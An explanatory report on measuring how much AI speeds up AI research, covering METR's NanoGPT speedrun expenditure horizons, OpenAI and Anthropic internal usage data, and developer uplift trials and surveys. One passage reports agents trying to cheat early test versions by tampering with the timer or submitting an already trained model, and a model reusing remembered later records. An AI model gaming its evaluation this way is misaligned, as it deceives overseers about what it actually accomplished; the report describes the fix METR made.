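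The model's estimates of hours worked were probably too low. For the same six records, the contributors reported a total 1.58 times the model's. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a small patch that the model estimated at about seven. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 1,650 hours for the whole contest, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the total could be from about 1,100 to 2,700 hours, even without other sources of error. The factor is also based on only two contributors, who were unusually good at this work.

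The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that the interviews and the language model both gave roughly 16 hours per 1%. This overstates their agreement, because the interviews gave 14 hours, and the model's estimate was 10 hours before a correction based on the interviews raised it to 16.

The right comparison for an agent's cost is what people have paid recently, since the agent starts where they left off. Early records cost about $200 per 1% reduction in training time, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already paid to develop. From record 19, in January 2025, each 1% took around 16 hours of labor, or $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The totals are at least consistent with that rate, since about $200,000 of the estimated labor went into this later period. That would pay for 80 successive 1% reductions, shortening training by 55%, compared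 with an actual reduction of 57%.

The steadiness of the price is surprising, since good ideas should run out. The contributors said the remaining ideas became harder to find, but their tools and intuition improved enough to roughly offset this. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

The estimate leaves out background thinking, outside research, and the work of people who tried but never set a record, so the true cost is probably higher than $2,500. It also leaves out the contributors' computing, but this matters less because computing cost less than a tenth as much as their labor.

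### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which had cut training to 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for running experiments in parallel. The software around the agents pushed them to continue, because they often declared themselves finished before trying very hard.

Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if no version is really better. To remove this effect, METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The reruns confirmed none of the improvements from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

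Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, that corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3%, or 1.1 seconds. GPT-5.5's horizon of $2,300 corresponds to 0.9%. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of labor, slightly less than the contributors reported for an average record. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty's loose reading of the evidence had put an agent's contribution to an optimization problem much higher, at between a week and a month of professional work.

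METR thinks the agents wasted much of what they spent on experiments, the largest part of their costs, because they always had so many chips available. Better management would make the same gains cheaper but probably would not lengthen the horizons much, because the agents have found most of what they will find by the time the curves cross. Since the cost saving must be smaller than the horizon, Opus 4.8 working alone saved less than $3,300 on this problem, compared with the $250,000 of human labor in the contest so far. METR's conclusion that autonomous agents had barely affected progress on NanoGPT seems right for these models.

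### How much depends on the human estimate

Because the human price is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher price. Dividing each horizon by its assumed price gives the speedup at which people catch up with agents.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
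| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold increase in the human price makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. METR argues that the speedup at the crossing, where people overtake the agent, should be steadier than the budget. This holds for human prices above $2,500, because Opus 4.8 is already near its ceiling. But at $1,000, people overtake the agent before it has found anything substantial, and the speedup is only an eleventh of the main estimate. The uncertainty in the correction factor alone allows human prices from about $1,600 to $3,900, and the lower end is in the range where the speedup changes most.

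Another problem with the $14,400 figure is that it exceeds the $10,000 budget for a run. It is apparently based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money, although the newer models were still improving after spending thousands of dollars. If Opus 4.8 had kept improving, its horizon at that price would be longer.

The ranking of the models holds up better. Opus 4.8 leads at the two higher prices, and GPT-5.5 leads by only $40 at the lowest. But with one run per model, a $1,000 difference between these two could easily be luck. The gap between them and the older models that achieved nothing is the safer finding.

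### Which improvements were worth keeping

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the project would accept. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the larger gains came from changes the maintainer would reject. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, so the acceptable part was about 0.9%, which people would have produced for roughly $2,250. The acceptable part of GPT-5.5's speedup was about 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 in human work.

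The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the agent found by studying how long each step took. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, so that the model reached the target about 60 steps sooner. The rejected changes were fitted too closely to the exact target. One froze part of the network when the error came within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time in the contest but would be fragile anywhere else.

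Much of the rest involved adjusting numerical settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs." GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely of this kind. The maintainer would accept many such changes but thought them less useful for other models, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to measure progress in AI research generally. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that came out of the speedrun in 2024, cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train far larger models. Measuring dollars per 1% speedup would not account for that wider use.

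Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the test, for instance by interfering with the timer or supplying an already trained model. METR moved the timer and scoring into files the agents could not edit.

The models' possible memory of later records was harder to deal with. In earlier runs that started from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. GPT-5.5 made very similar changes without mentioning where they came from. METR discarded these runs and started again from record 78. When questioned, no model showed any knowledge of later records, not even Opus 4.8, whose training data extended to May 2026.

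Starting from a later record introduces a different bias, because record 78 already included work by AI. If agents had already found some of the easier improvements, the measured horizons would be too short. An older starting point avoids that problem, but leaves more published improvements that the models could remember. Developers may also train their models on the speedrun, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do. METR is inconsistent about the effect of such training, warning in one place that it would make the horizon misleadingly short and in another that it would overstate what agents can do.

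### Newer models

The models in the July study are no longer the leading ones, and The Decoder pointed out that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR (2026) has since tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest, and used the same task to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its strong performance in the budget speedrun and on information from Anthropic. A better score at one budget can't be converted into an expenditure horizon because it does not show at what budget people would overtake the model.

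*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, covers more models on a related contest in which participants improve only the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the model's weights. It includes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models and reports how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each one closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
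|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

After a day, Fable 5 had closed more than twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so METR's July figures probably understate what agents could do by the autumn. Fable 5 still had diminishing returns, with the second half of its gain taking almost eight times as long as the first. Prime Intellect compares the models at equal numbers of agent-hours, experiments or output tokens. Finding the budget at which people overtake the models would require the dollar cost of each run and an estimate of what the human record cost.

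The agents also had public work to draw on. In a separate experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and the agents could not improve on the baseline. Their successes may therefore have come largely from recombining known techniques. The novelty check is a harsh test, though, because people recombine known techniques too. Three of the six human records in METR's interviews drew on outside papers.

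### Research that does not fit

The speedrun suits the method because its progress has been fairly regular. Since record 19, no single contribution has cut training time by more than 8%. In a field where months of work produce nothing and then one idea produces a very large gain, the average price per 1% improvement does not reliably predict what the next $10,000 will buy. A single agent run there would usually score zero, and occasionally score high enough to make the average meaningless.

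Unsolved mathematical problems are an extreme case, because a complete proof earns most of the credit. METR's survey allows the probability of success to be used instead of the size of the improvement. That could work for agents, which can attempt the same conjecture hundreds of times, but plotting the human curve would require many separate teams to attempt it at different budgets.

Another obstacle is that some results are slow or expensive to check. A speedrun entry takes less than two minutes to train, though checking it may take many runs. METR says that confirming a change to how a laboratory trains its largest models may cost millions of dollars, and it expects the method to work better for making finished models cheaper to run. Small tests are not always a safe substitute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that the speedrun, for example, does not capture effects that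 depend on a model's size.

Agents may be weaker at research that has no agreed score to improve. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Expenditure horizons are therefore easiest to measure on the kind of work where agents are likely to be strongest, and METR acknowledges that choosing such problems could overstate how useful the agents are.

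The July study may also understate AI's usefulness, because it compares people working alone with agents working alone. If people choose well when to use an agent, the two together should do better than either alone at any budget. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

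## What AI laboratories' own records show

METR's budget experiment covered a single contest, with agents working alone. AI companies have records of their own researchers using agents every day to build new models. OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of such records, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). Both draw heavily on the use of coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

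Usage records show how long agents ran, how much text they produced and, with some interpretation, whether they finished their tasks. They do not show how long a person would have taken, or whether anyone would have done the work without AI. OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the median researcher in these reports may not be a scientist who designs experiments.

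### Agent-workdays

In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

One agent running for 24 hours accounts for only three workdays, so an average of 5.7 workdays requires researchers to run more than one agent at once. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, on average. OpenAI's September figures for these peaks include subagents, which are agents launched by other agents to do part of a job.

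Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, gives the example of a researcher whose four agents run for a combined 25 hours in a day. The total is the same whether the agents set up five useful experiments, set up three useful ones and two dead ends, or spend much of the day retrying failures. Agent-workdays can also fall when agents become more useful, for example if a new model does the same job in half the time.

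Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) nevertheless described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. OpenAI has also used the number commercially. Its essay on why customers buy more as models improve, *The work now within reach* (2026), cites the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what more capable AI makes possible.

### Daily use at list prices

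The table shows the daily value of agent use, at list prices, for the median and 90th-percentile researcher. The April and June figures come from Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, and the October figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September figures follow from the percentage increases EconoTimes reported.

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
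|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | – |
| June | about $150 | – |
| August | about $600 | more than $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Emberson fitted a trend to this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the fourfold rise from August to October matches a doubling every month. The growth began before August, from a very low base. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), median use in the research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

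Between August and October, agent-workdays per researcher rose by roughly 80%, while the median daily dollar value quadrupled. This suggests that each hour of agent time became more expensive, although the comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other a median. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase in dollar value could reflect a shift to more expensive models or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity.

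The median is also a poor guide to the total. If one researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day and half used at least $2,400, the average must have been at least $3,260, even if everyone below the median used nothing. The heaviest tenth of users exceeded $23,000, so it was not a maximum, although Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers were burning "up to $23,000 a day".

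The November report compares agent use with human labor costs. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day, the median researcher's AI use exceeded one day's salary in September and equaled two days' salary in October. A laboratory that pays its staff more would reach these points later.

### How often agents finish the job

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and calculated success rates only for tasks where the classifier could find evidence of the outcome.

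These hours are estimates, not timings of people at work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use inside and outside OpenAI, also used a privacy-preserving automated system to estimate how long requests would take an experienced person. Such estimates can be far off, as they were for WeirdML, and even a twofold error could move a task into a different group.

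EconoTimes reported the following rates of success without human intervention from the November report.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method for this comparison, so the rates are not directly comparable with those in the September report. The earlier rates counted successes with human help, which the November rates exclude. From roughly February to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Under the new method, a task on which the agent needed one sentence of correction counts the same as one on which it produced nothing usable, so 46% probably understates how often agents were helpful.

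The rates also imply a much shorter time horizon than METR's tests do. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two October rates, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but two hours is far shorter than the work week reported for recent models on METR's tasks. Naam's comparison also found a large gap.

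In September OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, which could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose that 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain cases. The success rate without the uncertain cases is 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. It would probably be below 57% if researchers tend to abandon a session without comment when the agent is making no progress. Excluding uncertain cases is still better than guessing, if readers know how many there were.

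Success also varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). This variation makes the trend harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. If a laboratory at first delegated only serving code, then added monitoring until it made up 39% of delegated tasks, its overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

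That example is extreme, but the mix of work at OpenAI did change. The September report classified the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. OpenAI cautioned in November that changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the higher success rates.

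Delegation can also hide progress, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve, which lowers the overall success rate. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight estimated human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Better agents probably account for part of this rise in longer tasks, since the success rate doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones, but the records cannot show how much.

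### Code, experiments and capability

OpenAI also tracks how many experiments its researchers run. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

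In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's charts as showing that by November, lines of code changed per contributor had increased roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. If code volume were a good measure of research, eight times as much code should have led to many more experiments. One likely explanation is that the supply of chips now limits how many experiments researchers can run. They may also be running larger experiments, or using the extra code for other things.

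Lines of code are a poor measure of labor. An agent may write 500 lines where an experienced programmer would write 50, and somebody has to maintain all 500. Grendel1209 also doubted that changes in code volume track productivity closely, and OpenAI describes such figures as easy to gather but hard to interpret.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a two-day project counts for more than a quick fix. Its model Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, compared with less than 1% in February.

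This measure is closer to a human-time equivalent than a count of lines or agent-hours is, but it does not mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer people. If Claude's share includes projects that staff would never have had time for, the total amount of work has grown and human hours may not have fallen. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings of how much of a task it led, which may be wrong.

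Because the final product of this research is a better model, the November report includes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss leaves out the later gains from reinforcement learning. Either measure can improve because researchers had better ideas or because the company used more chips, so neither isolates the contribution of labor.

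### What $2,400 a day replaces

At $150 an hour, $2,400 buys 16 hours of work. A hypothetical day shows why this does not mean that AI does the work of two additional people for the median OpenAI researcher.

Suppose a researcher gives agents eight tasks. Each would take a person three hours and uses $300 of AI at list prices. The agents complete 46% of the tasks without help, the October rate for tasks of this length. Someone at the laboratory would otherwise have done half of the completed work, and the rest consists of extra checks and variations that nobody would have had time for. The researcher spends 30 minutes checking each of the eight results.

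| | Human hours | Value at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 24.0 | $3,600 |
| Tasks the agents complete | 11.0 | $1,656 |
| Completed work that people would otherwise have done | 5.5 | $828 |
| The same, minus four hours of checking | 1.5 | $228 |

The AI use is worth $2,400 at list prices, but it saves only $228 of human labor. If each task cost $150, the researcher could delegate 16 tasks for the same $2,400. If people would otherwise have done all of that work and checking took ten minutes per task, the agents would save about 19 hours of labor, worth $2,900. Spending is the same on both days, so it can't be used alone to estimate how much labor the agents saved.

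The example leaves out some benefits. A failed attempt may still save time for the person who takes over, and the extra checks may prevent an expensive mistake. These benefits improve the research rather than replace labor, and their value has no particular connection to the number of tokens the agents used.

An ordinary business that willingly pays $2,400 a day for AI presumably expects at least that much value in return. This inference is weaker at OpenAI, where extra use costs staff little and the company does not pay its own list prices. If supplying the AI cost a third of the list price, an expected benefit of $800 a day would justify $2,400 of daily use at list prices.

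Running a coding agent may cost OpenAI more than operating the chips, however, because it can take those chips away from other research. The list price does not show this added cost. In August, new security restrictions cut the computing power assigned to one kind of training and experimentation with OpenAI's Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI shifted chips to similar work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction.

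### Reasons to think research is faster

OpenAI did not claim that its research had sped up by as much as these figures. It expects overall progress to lag behind them, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and slow down the rest of the work. Limited computing power may also become a tighter constraint. But OpenAI said the findings fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

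Some of the most direct evidence comes from work that people stopped doing. Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where they were asking them instead. Staff report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The agents probably replaced human labor here, but OpenAI did not publish the number of hours saved.

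The November report also includes a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, so the agents replace four people, or two-thirds of a person for each of the six who remain.

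At METR's hourly rate, two-thirds of a working day is worth $800, a third of the $2,400 list-price figure. The two would match if a researcher cost the company $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year, which is conceivable for senior staff at a leading AI company. The survey is a better guide to replaced labor than the spending figures because its questions are directly about people. But respondents did not actually have to give up a colleague, and three months may be too short to notice the loss of someone whose ideas take a year to produce results.

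Agents also seem to replace mostly the labor of carrying out other people's plans. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in the September report. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

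In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

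Grendel1209 argued that OpenAI's records are evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should also have had a large effect at OpenAI. Experiments per researcher there have barely increased. This is a reasonable challenge, but it relies heavily on the number of experiments. Agents could speed up progress without increasing that number if they help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

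## Trials and surveys of how much faster researchers work with AI

The time and cost comparisons so far have mostly been between a person and an AI system. But researchers usually work with AI, so the relevant measure is uplift, or how much more a researcher produces with AI than without it. OpenAI's records could not show uplift because nearly everyone in them already had agents.

AI can speed up researchers considerably without being able to replace them. Suppose it does half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and is no help with the other half. Forty hours of work then takes 22 hours, an uplift of 1.8, but the AI could not replace the researcher because half the job would remain undone. Even an infinitely fast AI system would raise the uplift only to 2, unless it learned to do some of the other half.

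### The ideal experiment

In the ideal experiment, a laboratory would divide its researchers at random into two groups and let only one group use AI for several months. Both groups would have the same chips and support staff. Judges who did not know which group had used AI would then value everything the researchers produced, and the ratio of the two averages would be the uplift. This ratio would reflect time lost to bad AI output and any gain from choosing better projects. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI heavily may have been faster, or more ambitious, to begin with.

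A company competing to release models has little reason to take AI away from half its researchers, so experimenters have run smaller trials. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on one complex programming task. AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Giving all the engineers the same task makes their times easier to compare, but the task may not resemble their usual work.

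### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) ran a randomized trial on real work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use.

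When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, at $150 an hour. The time they reported included any changes that a reviewer asked for afterwards. The measured effect was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues corrected the raw difference of 34% in average times because the developers' own forecasts showed that the AI group had happened to get slightly harder tasks.

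Developers and experts had wrongly expected AI to save time. The developers forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers' time forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

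Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. With AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

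The slowdown is now a dated result. It came from 16 developers using old models on mature projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant to current surveys. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but it had increased their time by 19%, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

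### Why the trial was hard to repeat

In August 2025, METR began a larger version of its trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time the returning developers took by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR (2026) considered these figures an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

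The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

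Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, plus two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial will measure a cut of 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. But in the example, 67% overstates the benefit if the developer would never have done the two large tasks by hand.

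Other problems arose after the random assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If others dropped the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would be too short and AI would look less useful than it was. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long the agent's task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality under the two conditions, for example by writing more tests or documentation in one.

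### Speed and value

Because such trials had become so difficult, METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's whole output was with AI).

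METR illustrates the difference with an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speed uplift of 3.9. But if the website is worth only as much as six hours of ordinary research, the week produced 42 hours' worth of value, a value uplift of 1.05.

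| What METR asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, early 2026 | 3x |
| Value, early 2026 (three wordings) | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value, March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3x |
| Value, March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5x |

For one value question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. For a third, they estimated what fraction of that month's value they would have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third should imply roughly the same gain from AI, but they did not, which suggests that many people found the questions hard.

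The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The survey's figure for March 2025 can be roughly checked against the 2025 trial. The 1.3-fold gain is almost exactly what the trial's developers forecast at about the same time, before the trial measured a slowdown. Survey respondents may have done work that suited AI better, but the match still casts some doubt on their estimates. If people in 2026 still overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, a reported doubling would be an actual gain of about 1.3-fold. However, there is no particular reason to expect the error to have stayed the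 same size, and METR itself thinks averages as high as the survey's are plausible.

METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis covers only tasks for which the staff chose to use the agent, so METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on how much the agent speeds up their work.

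### The fourfold claim at Anthropic

The best-known self-report comes from the system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. According to METR, this was a 130-person Slack poll.

Anthropic said it took the figure seriously but, like OpenAI, expected overall progress to speed up by less, partly because testing ideas takes computing power. It estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling its speed this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

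Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the system card did not clearly define "productivity uplift". Read literally, the term means that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A much weaker reading is that the tasks people now do would take four times as long without AI. Under the weaker reading, an employee who spent all week on tasks like the academic's website could truthfully report a very large uplift.

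Redwood Research's own guess, on the literal reading, was about 1.55x. It also argued that a true fourfold speedup would have much larger consequences than Anthropic suggested. In its rough model, if computing power stays the same, the speedup in research on better algorithms equals the labor speedup raised to the power of 0.55, so a fourfold labor speedup makes this research about 2.1 times as fast. Counting such research as two-thirds of AI progress gives an overall speedup of about 1.75, and a labor speedup of 5.3 would double the pace of AI progress. The model's constants are guesses, but the disagreement shows that a productivity figure means little unless readers know what question it answers. Anthropic published more about the survey in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7.

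Estimates for an earlier model show a similar gap between individual and overall gains. Sixteen Anthropic employees reported a median gain of 100% from Claude Opus 4.6, or twice as much work done. In a podcast released in February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%. Both figures could be right if chips and other limits held back the company as a whole. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published that month and wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

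The Mythos Preview card also includes a separate survey of 18 people on whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. METR later summarized this as four people who thought the model could replace such a researcher, leaving out the 50%. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of the staff, the proportion of all staff who would give the same answer as these four could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

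Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. In each case the contribution appeared to be real, but smaller than, or different from, what people first thought. In some apparent discoveries, the model had carefully carried out a plan that a person specified. This is a reason to be wary of surveys taken in a model's first few weeks, when people remember the task it has just transformed and have not yet run into the next obstacle.

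In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with existing trends.

### Anchoring on expectations

Respondents may also anchor on a number they already have in mind. After months of experience in the 2025 trial, developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, close to their forecast of 24%. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the lowest value gains of any group in the 2026 survey. They may have corrected for a known bias, or anchored on the earlier result and corrected too much.

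The answer options in a survey can also anchor responses. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for its 2025 staff survey, offered options such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Someone with only a vague sense of being faster may pick a band near the middle of the list, whatever percentages it contains. Asking for a number without bands avoids this, but people may then name the first round multiple that comes to mind.

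### A day's run for months of work

The most dramatic claims are that a single AI run does months of human research. Kosmos, a system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a broad goal and works for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analyzing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. Scientists who collaborated with the company estimated that a 20-cycle run was equivalent to an average of six months of their own research. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate.

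The scientists estimated the six months after seeing the results, and nobody timed the work. In hindsight, it is hard to know how many dead ends a person would have followed, or whether anyone would have spent half a year on the question at all. Checking the report would also use up some of the time saved. If a report contained 100 statements, about 20 would be wrong, and the reader would not know which. At five hours per statement, checking them all would take 500 hours, about half of the estimated six months.

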